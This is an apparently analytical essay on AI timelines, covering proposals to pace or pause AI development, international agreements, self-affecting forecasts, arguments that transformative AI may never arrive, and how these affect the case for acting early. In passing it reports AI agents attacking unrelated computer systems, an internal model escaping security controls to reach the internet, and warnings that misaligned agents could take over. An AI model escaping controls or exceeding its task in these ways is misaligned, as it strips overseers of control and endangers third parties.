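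Amodei went further in September. He had thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, since the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries then agree on limits on the rate of progress, and that they try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step.

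His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law based on five principles, including the waiting period. He still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the September essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI's own training delay that month came after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said the limits would loosen as safety methods improve. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore (2026)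 reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such a limit might not delay SAR at all, but it would affect what companies may build afterward.

These companies agree that AI is moving too fast, but they want different remedies, and each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Amodei has asked for an exemption from American antitrust law, which can make it illegal for competitors to agree to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every leading developer to agree on a method.

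The US government has already restricted access to AI models abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, released that week, and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. AFP also confirmed the order and described a wave of criticism, in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (Digital Journal, 2026).

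The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The order is good evidence that a government will withdraw a leading model at short notice. It is much weaker evidence for a long pause in research, because it only restricted who could use two finished models, and the company could still train others. It could have slowed research if Anthropic's foreign-born staff had lost access, but Reuters could not establish whether they would.

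Leicht expects the United States to try to slow AI down in the near future, with or without a deal with China. He thinks politicians who have no clever method ready will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. He gives no probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation derails transformative AI by 2043 at 30%, but this was a guess, made before any leading company had delayed a training run for safety.

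Some measures appear more likely than others. Companies have already made short voluntary delays. The head of a leading company supports a legal waiting period, and the new Congress will have to decide whether it wants one. No head of a leading company supports a moratorium or a cap that would delay progress by a year. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the steps companies have taken so far delay progress by days or weeks. That is hardly a "substantial" slowdown, so the project's 2027 forecast, which is conditional on there being no such slowdown, still applies.

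### International agreements

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress. Since American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States could not slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as the race allowed.

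The lead in months may understate the American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the gap in AI compute matters more, and the United States has about nine times as much as China. By Gan's rule, a country with a ninth of the compute progresses a third as fast. Chinese companies also learn from American models and sometimes steal American methods, as Lifland and Halstead point out in their proposal for domestic rules, so an American slowdown would slow them too. A national moratorium would therefore delay the first SAR anywhere by more than China's current lag suggests, though by less than the length of the moratorium if China kept going.

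Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is one of two agreements that Lifland says the negotiators could aim for. It would control the pace of AI internationally as part of a wider set of policies. In that plan, countries reach an agreement before they pass serious laws at home. Lifland and colleagues have since come to think it may be better to begin with domestic rules and extend them abroad.

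The other, Plan S, is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed in 2022. Members would keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. People could still use existing AI.

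The draft sets no end date. The halt lasts until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, which makes it a moratorium in Ord's sense. If nobody ever lifted it, it would become a form of "never". The limit on training would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a legal run could match a model trained with a thousand times as much compute after seven and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. If the ban cut the yearly improvement to 25%, the same gain would take 31 years. How long the agreement would hold AI back thus depends more on the research ban than on the limit on chips, even though research is harder to inspect.

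### Forecasts that cause a slowdown

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down, warning that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If companies do slow down and no swarm appears by September 2027, critics could list the warning among the failed predictions about AI, even though it may have been correct about what would have happened without the slowdown.

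In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to control it. Britain locked down a week later, and far fewer people died in that first wave. Some commentators then cited the figure as a failed forecast without mentioning its condition.

A forecaster can try to include the reaction to her own forecast. Say that there is a 60% chance of SAR by a certain date if nobody slows down, that a slowdown would push it past that date, and that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability she publishes. If she publishes 60%, the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the true probability drops to 42%. If she publishes 42% instead, fewer people are alarmed, and the true probability rises to 47%. The figure that remains correct after she publishes it, p, has to satisfy

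p = 0.6 × (1 − p/2)

which gives 46%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can allow for its own effect in this way, provided that people's reaction changes smoothly with the published number.

Governments can respond abruptly to a forecast. If a government will pause AI whenever the published probability of transformative AI exceeds 50%, and will otherwise do nothing, the forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In a case where the true probability is 60% without a pause and zero with one, publishing any figure above 50% makes the true probability zero, and publishing any other figure leaves it at 60%. No unconditional forecast can then be accurate, but a forecaster can still publish an honest conditional one.

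A forecast that powerful AI is close can also speed up development by attracting investors or persuading a government to start racing before its rivals do, which helps the forecast come true. Adding the condition "if nobody slows down" does not prevent this, because the condition excludes slowdowns but not the faster progress that extra money and effort can bring.

### Who needs which forecast

An unconditional forecast can badly mislead an official who is deciding whether to support a pause. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a pause and no chance with one, and forecasters think the official's government is 80% likely to pause. Their unconditional forecast is 12%, which is low only because they expect a pause. The official reads it, decides that the danger is too unlikely to justify a pause, and votes against one. If enough of her colleagues do the same,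 the chance rises to 60%.

An American senator voting on an American pause should use a forecast that leaves out only her own decision. It should still include the chance that war closes the chip factories, that investors become too worried to keep investing, or that Chinese developers slow down for their own reasons. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so she would have to add back the slowdowns outside her control before using them.

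A student choosing between a job now and a degree that ends in 2029 doesn't get to decide whether AI is paused, and neither does a hospital preparing a five-year budget. Both have to plan around when transformative AI will actually arrive, so they need the probability of each measure that could delay it, including the ones they oppose.

A forecast without slowdowns might give SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of October 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of December. If there is a 50% chance of no further slowdown, a 30% chance of a waiting period that delays SAR by two months, and a 20% chance of a cap or moratorium that delays it by at least a year, the chance by the end of December falls to 45%. This is the weighted average of 60% in the first case, 50% in the second, and almost zero in the third. It would be lower still if governments are more likely to act when progress is fastest.

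The cases matter to the student as well as the total, because a slowdown would change what work is available and not only when transformative AI arrives. A proposal by Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote at least 25% of their compute to published safety research. Someone training for that field might find far more jobs with a slowdown than without one.

Some people need both kinds of forecast. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a training run should ask what would happen if the company went ahead, assuming rivals and regulators behave as they probably will. If the executive chooses to delay, the finance department should budget for the delay.

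## Reasons transformative AI might never arrive

Transformative AI might never arrive because a moratorium is never lifted, because the technology is impossible, or because AI has large effects without meeting a forecaster's test for "transformative". Collapse without recovery, discussed earlier, adds perhaps 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI never arrives. These possibilities overlap, since a permanent moratorium could cover a technology that was impossible anyway, so a forecaster can't simply add their probabilities.

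### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review of their book of that name, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-like AI. It has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
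2. Mathematics can describe such systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Intelligent behavior needs the whole system, since even partial damage to a brain impairs it.

Landgrebe and Smith support the second premise by arguing that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many cases can differ from what happens in any one case over time. In an example they borrow from economics, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 on each coin toss. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round and has half a percent of her starting money left after 100 rounds. They argue that human life keeps producing situations unlike those in any training data, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

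Reviewers have attacked the second and fourth premises. Simon (2023) calls the claim that AI can't adequately model complex systems the linchpin of the book. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the book shows at most that such models are impractical with current mathematics, and a perfect model may not be needed. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, but this analogy helps their critics, since airlines find weather forecasts very useful. A partial emulation that could do a scientist's work would be enough for transformative AI.

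The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is also weak. People learn from a limited past too, with no guarantee that they will cope with what comes next. Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains do cope without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. But they also hold that the mind is entirely physical, so on their view evolution produced a physical system that copes, without a mathematical model of it. They would need to show why training could never do the same.

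Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to the physics argument that a computer could simulate a brain. That argument relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require measuring the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can do. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies aren't trying to do that.

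Some of their claims look weaker now than when they were made. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI would need a mathematical model of human dialogue, and that no such model could exist. AI systems now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Even if these conversations aren't dialogue in the full sense, as Landgrebe and Smith could argue, it is unclear why AI would need dialogue in that sense to transform the economy.

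In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that high test scores show little, because the answers leak into training data. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known coding test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. That prediction has already failed in mathematics, where AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades and had no written proofs to memorize.

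The mathematical results are much less informative about hands-on skill, or about work with no clear test of success. Landgrebe and Smith think practical skill operates below consciousness and so could never be turned into training data. If they are right, AI might never do every human job, but it could still do most research.

### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation. They argue that nobody could find the right program by learning from human behavior, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

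They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in every kind of situation and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She only has to find, with some reasonable probability, a program that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they prove it intractable by contradiction:

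1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it data of which one of two things is true. Either a small program predicts every answer perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss.
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new data. If any of them clearly beats chance, the first case is true.
4. The method has now told the two cases apart quickly. But an earlier proof shows that this can't be done quickly, on the standard assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

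*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains the problem with the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behavior, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. Some data are unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random, but human behavior has far more structure. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

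Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out learning that is known to be possible. Every step still works with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, in place of "human behavior". Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly bright.

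A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human behavior and a demonstration that it is hard to learn. The demonstration might use the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. But if the training data include their written steps, or computer code for the same algorithm, the learning problem may become easy. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human-like AI to be unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

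Van Rooij and colleagues inferred from their theorem that today's systems are "decoys" whose performance can't scale up to human-level complexity. They apply this to single abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving as well as to the whole mind. AI reasoning and problem-solving have both improved enormously since 2024, which counts against the inference, although no AI result can refute a valid theorem about arbitrary data. Even a sound version of the theorem would cover only AI that behaves like people. A system that did excellent science in a thoroughly inhuman way would fail Dr. Ingenia's test but could still be transformative.

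### Gödel's theorem and human insight

An older argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas added that these are statements "which we can see to be true" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). Since a computer program is a formal system, Lucas concluded that a human mind, which can see a truth the system can't prove, is not a computer program. The physicist Roger Penrose later used a version of this argument to claim that mathematical insight isn't computable.

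The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply in 1960. Gödel's statement is true only if the system is consistent, so a person can see that it is true only if she knows the system is consistent. She doesn't know this about a system as complicated as a brain or a large AI model. She can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so their reasoning may not be consistent.

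The new AI proofs don't settle this dispute, because any proof that a computer can check lies inside a formal system by definition. But they do show that the dispute has little practical importance. Even if Lucas was right, the statements that machines can't prove might not include any that matter to medicine, engineering or AI research. His argument therefore deserves almost no weight in forecasts.

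### Tests that AI might never pass

AI could also transform the world without meeting a forecaster's definition of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. It would therefore be a mistake to quote them as skeptics who say "never".

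Their examples show how a strict test could go unmet. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. People resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and some places ban AI from giving legal advice. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform such institutions and don't treat the obstacles as permanent. Slow adoption means a late date rather than "never", unless some of the work stays reserved for people indefinitely.

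People may plausibly continue to prefer humans as judges, priests, athletes and perhaps politicians. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. This preference is more of a problem for a test like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders', which requires AI to be deployed in nearly all valuable work.

Whether AI ever passes a test of automation may also depend on whether the test covers a fixed year's jobs or current jobs. Around three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. By any reasonable test, machines have automated the jobs of 1800, but people moved into new jobs, so machines have never done 90% of the work that existed at any given time. The same might happen with AI if people keep paying one another for whatever machines don't do. Karnofsky's list of 2016 jobs and the February 2026 poll's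 list of 2025 roles both avoid this problem.

AI's abilities could also stall. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That result is compatible with the evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, where people still direct much of the work. If the gap never closed, AI might keep making researchers faster without ever replacing them, and SAR would not arrive. If the data bottleneck that Tadepalli finds plausible were permanent, SAR could arrive without TED-AI ever following. A few months of failed tests aren't enough to conclude that either limit is permanent, and AI has closed many similar gaps since 2020.

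### Bans that would have to last for centuries

A ban prevents transformative AI only if it holds for as long as anyone wants to build it. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, through a war, a change of government or a secret project, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. For even odds of lasting 500 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.14%.

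Societies have restrained other technologies, with mixed results:

| Technology | Restraint | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | The shogun's government controlled gunmaking from the early 1600s | About 250 years, until Western warships arrived |
| Biological weapons | International treaty in force since 1975 | 51 years, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
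| Supersonic passenger flight over the United States | Federal ban in 1973 | 52 years, until the president ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Human cloning | Laws and professional norms after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997 | 29 years, with no confirmed birth |
| Babies from edited embryos | International scientific statement in 2015 | 3 years, until a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins |
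| Some gene-splicing experiments | Voluntary moratorium in 1974 | Less than a year, until scientists agreed on safety rules |

The Japanese case is the only one that lasted for centuries, and historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns. Japan's restraint depended on isolation and on having no serious military rival, and it ended when rivals appeared. A worldwide ban on AI would have no outsiders to end it, but any country could gain a great deal by leaving.

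Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for a lasting ban, and the one Ord chose. But a country that clones people gains no obvious military or commercial advantage, and few scientists want to do it. Many people want to build powerful AI, and some governments regard it as a contest. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes a September speech to the United Nations in which President Trump said that whoever wins at AI wins. By Sinha's count, safety fears have also dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Such fears could lead to a ban, but it would have to stay in force when they fade.

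Enforcement would also get harder over time. Enriching uranium for a bomb in secret stays about as hard over the decades, but better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of a forbidden training run. A ban on research would slow that decline but probably not stop it. Inspectors would have to keep tightening the limits for as long as the ban lasted, and the limits would eventually have to cover the kind of computers people now have at home.

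A government could in principle enforce a ban for a very long time by using AI to watch every laboratory and computer. But Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes very advanced surveillance if it changes the world enough. By the time such a ban could prevent superintelligence, transformative AI might therefore already have arrived.

People could also give up on developing transformative AI. That would be more likely if AI progress stalled for decades and investors lost interest, but AI research has already recovered from two AI winters. Giving up would be permanent only if every later generation also stayed uninterested.

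### Davidson's estimate from past failure

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) offers a method for forecasting AGI that includes a probability that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI.

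Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the chance of nuclear war earlier, starts by giving the first trial a 50% chance. That is far too high for AGI in 1956, so Davidson lets the user choose a first-trial probability, 1/X. In his main version, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

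He thinks X should be between 100 and 1,000, judging from how often other ambitious research fields have achieved their aims. With X at 300 and 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Counting trials by research effort instead of years raises the chance to 8%, and counting them by compute raises it to 15%, because both have grown so fast.

Every version of this formula approaches 100% if the trials go on forever. To allow for "never", Davidson gives some initial weight to AGI being impossible and updates it as the failures accumulate, in the way described earlier for any settled but hidden "never". These are his results when the initial weight is 20%:

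| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossible | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on impossible by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing from 64 years of failure, but someone who in 1956 gave it a one in ten chance of arriving each year ought to move much closer to thinking it is impossible. That is why the last row gives AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2036 than the row above it. Davidson considers such a large update implausible and takes it as a reason to reject very high first-trial probabilities.

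He gives impossibility an initial weight of 10% in his central forecast and 20% in his low-end forecast. He says he set these weights by intuition, and he raised them to include the view that AGI is so hard that a century of work would have a negligible chance of achieving it.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson agrees that AI research isn't literally a series of trials, but argues that other reasonable methods would give similar answers from the same inputs. The larger limitation is that he chose to ignore everything AI had achieved. His central forecast gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and both now look far too low.

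The same omission affects his 10%. With X at 300, seventy years of failure raise it to about 12%. But the progress since 2020 is surely more likely if AGI is possible than if it isn't. If that progress is five times as likely, which is only a guess, the 12% falls to just under 3%.

### How much to set aside for "never"

Few forecasters publish a figure for "never". The nearest that individual forecasters have come are these:

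| Forecaster | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | In effect 100% | AGI is impossible |
| Davidson, 2021 | 10% (20% in his low-end case) | AGI is impossible or extremely hard, before updating on past failure |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | At most 59% | No transformative AI by 2100, on their strict test |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | At most 6% | No AGI by 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | At most about 10% | No transformative AI within 100 years |
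| Lifland, August 2026 | At most 10% | No Automated Coder by October 2070, assuming no slowdowns |

The last four rows give only upper limits on the probability of "never", because they also include late arrival. Müller and Bostrom's survey suggested an average probability between 4% and 18% that HLMI will never arrive, before counting catastrophes.

The argument for giving "never" almost no probability is that human brains already do what AGI would have to do, so the laws of physics allow it, and AI is improving fast enough to leave little time for a ban or a collapse. This is a persuasive argument that AGI is possible in principle, but it doesn't address cost. In 1980 physicists turned tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, but the process cost vastly more than the gold was worth, and nobody has made it profitable since. If transformative AI has to do all work at or below human cost, it could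 fail to arrive for a similar reason. The evidence also can't support putting "never" at 0.1%, which implies that a permanent ban, a permanent stall and a collapse without recovery have a combined chance of one in a thousand.

Humility about a technology nobody has built is a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it doesn't support the opposite view, that forecasters should keep 20% or more for "never". A forecaster who is unsure how hard SAR is should also allow for its being easier than she thinks. She can account for impossibility arguments she finds weak by giving them a small chance of being right. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that some argument like Landgrebe and Smith's is sound and applies to SAR, that adds one percentage point to "never".

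The probability of "never" depends heavily on the milestone. For a SAR expected within a few years, a forecaster might give a 1% chance that it is impossible, a 20% chance that a moratorium comes first, a 5% chance that such a moratorium never ends, and a 0.3% chance of collapse. "Never" then comes to about 2%. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' test, expected decades later, she might give a 5% chance that AI never becomes capable and cheap enough, a 10% chance that societies permanently ban AI or reserve too much work for people, and a 1.7% chance of collapse. "Never" then comes to about 16%. All of these inputs except the collapse figures are guesses. But to reach 20% for SAR, she would have to raise the chance that it is impossible from 1% to about 19%, for example, or assume that nearly every moratorium would last forever.

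## How disruption and "never" change the case for acting soon

A 2% chance that a SAR never arrives would hardly change anyone's plans, but a 30% chance that a harder milestone is never reached might. How much plans should change depends on the reason for acting soon, because the main arguments for urgency rely on different parts of the forecast.

### A modest chance with high stakes

Benjamin Todd makes the most common argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for a nonprofit that gives career advice. If 30% of experts think a plane will explode and 70% think it will be fine, he writes, nobody should conclude that it definitely won't. His argument runs as follows:

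1. AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people has a real chance of arriving before 2030. Todd thinks anyone who puts the chance below 10% is clearly overconfident.
2. Its arrival could be catastrophic, and society isn't ready.
3. Work done now could reduce the danger.
4. People should therefore start that work now, even though AI may well arrive later.

The value of preparing for AI is the chance that AI arrives multiplied by what the preparation would achieve if it did. Suppose a forecaster raises her probability that AI never arrives from 5% to 30% without changing the relative probabilities of the possible arrival dates. The chance of arrival falls from 95% to 70%, so the value of preparation falls by 26%. If preparing was worth twice as much as the next best use of her time, it is still worth about one and a half times as much. The alternative becomes the better choice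 only if it was already worth at least 74% as much as preparing.

Even a cut of a quarter may be too large, because it assumes that preparation achieves nothing if transformative AI never arrives. That is roughly right if it is impossible. But if a lasting ban prevents it, the ban may exist because people prepared. Some preparation, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers, is useful in any case.

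It also matters which arrivals "never" replaces. These illustrative forecasts all start from the one in the top row:

| Forecast | Within 5 years | 5 to 15 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 30% | 35% | 30% | 5% |
| "Never" rises evenly | 22% | 26% | 22% | 30% |
| "Never" replaces late arrivals | 30% | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Some early arrivals delayed | 20% | 45% | 30% | 5% |

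An emergency plan that helps only if AI arrives within five years might start with a 30% chance of being useful, and a training program that needs five years to produce its first graduates might start with a 65% chance. If a higher probability of "never" reduces the chance of every arrival date by the same proportion, both figures fall by that proportion, which can't change which option is better. If "never" replaces only late arrivals, as it would if the risks of war and bans built up over decades, the plan stays at 30% and the program drops to 40%.

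A delay has the opposite effect. The plan's chance of being useful falls to 20%, while the program's rises to 75%. A forecaster therefore has reason to put more effort into slow work, such as training people and building institutions, if they expect disruptions to delay AI, but not if they expect disruptions to prevent it.

### Extra weight for early arrival

Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, whereas many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, concludes from this that early arrival deserves more attention than its probability suggests. He assumes that returns diminish, so that an extra hour of work is worth less when more people are already working on the problem. The value of an extra hour aimed at early arrival, divided by its value if aimed at late arrival, is then

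(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here 1 stands for arrival within 20 years and 2 for arrival in the 50 years after that. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is the total work people will eventually do on it.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which favors work aimed at late arrival. Cotton-Barratt expects the true value to lie between the two. The individual estimates varied so much that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the conclusion.

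He left out the possibility that AI doesn't arrive within those 70 years. This doesn't affect the comparison if "never" reduces the probability of both periods by the same proportion, because it then cancels out of the ratio. But a delay would change the ratio. If disruptions moved a third of the early probability into the later period, 0.22 would fall to about 0.14, and early work would be twice as valuable instead of three times.

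Cotton-Barratt also sees disruption as a reason to work directly on the problem now, because an unforeseen event could ruin preparations that take decades to become useful. A crash that delays AI by five years gives a new training program time to produce graduates, but it may also bankrupt the program.

### Success within a few years, or a slowdown

Todd also argues that AI is improving because compute and research staff are growing quickly, and that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be good enough to pay for and carry out its own improvement, or progress will slow sharply. The yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is therefore highest in the next few years, which makes them the most important time to act.

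AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories. Todd thinks a shortage of the machines that print chips could hold that growth to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year instead of tripling. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if growth in research staff also slowed dramatically.

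Todd very roughly estimates that, "absent a major pause", transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in the next few years and a 30% chance of arriving after that but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers every other outcome, and he could assign all of it to "never" without changing the 40% on which the argument depends.

Delays affect this argument more. Todd expects that an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan or a regulatory crackdown could push large training runs back by several years. He doubts that a crackdown would stop AI forever, because AI's military and economic advantages are so large. A legal pause in 2028 would leave the spare chip capacity unused, so it would only postpone the decisive years. A financial crash might do more lasting damage, because companies would cancel factories and data centers that AI needs to start paying for its own growth. People who plan to work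 as hard as they can until 2030 because of Todd's argument may find that the date moves.

### The call for an immediate pause

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made an argument about 2027 alone. They expect a SAR that year unless developers deliberately slow down. They say companies are not on track to align one (make it reliably do what people intend), and that letting a misaligned SAR improve itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe. They therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

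Mowshowitz reports a similar call from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The possibility that war or a pandemic delays transformative AI, or that it never arrives, hardly weakens these calls, since one year leaves little time for anything to delay or stop its development. The chance of a deliberate slowdown doesn't weaken them either, because a slowdown is what their supporters want. Critics have to dispute the technical forecast, the danger, or the claim that a pause would work.

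Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it relies on superintelligence arriving after 2027, and also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A one-year pause with nothing to follow it would be an example of the second kind.

### Where "never" matters most

A higher probability of "never" can reverse a close comparison with another cause. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Suppose a $35 billion program would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, on a forecast with a 5% probability of "never". Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the program would save eight million lives on average, at about $4,400 each. If "never" rises to 30%, reducing the probability of every arrival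 date proportionally, the cost per life rises to about $5,900, and bed nets become the better choice. A $10 billion program with the same effect would be better than bed nets on either forecast.

Irreversible personal bets are more sensitive to delay and to the probability of "never". A woman of 35 might stop saving for retirement because she expects AI to have made everyone rich, or killed everyone, by the time she is 70. If the probability of "never" rises from 5% to 30%, the value of preparing for AI falls by about a quarter, but the chance that she ends up old and poor because AI never came rises sixfold. A delay of 40 years would be just as bad for her.

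Investors take a similar risk when they borrow to buy shares in AI companies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives soon. A longer wait leaves more time for an AI winter to crash these companies' share prices, or for rivals to overtake them. A five-year delay could cost these investors as much as "never".

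The same problem arises when a policy does harm whether or not dangerous AI is about to arrive. A pause, for example, reduces AI companies' revenue and may deprive patients of new medicines. Let's say it would do four times as much good as harm if AI would otherwise arrive within five years, and no good if it wouldn't. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of such an arrival is above 25%. In the table above, an even rise in "never" lowers that chance from 30% to 22%, so the pause is no longer worthwhile. If "never" replaces only late arrivals, the chance stays at 30% and the pause is still worthwhile.

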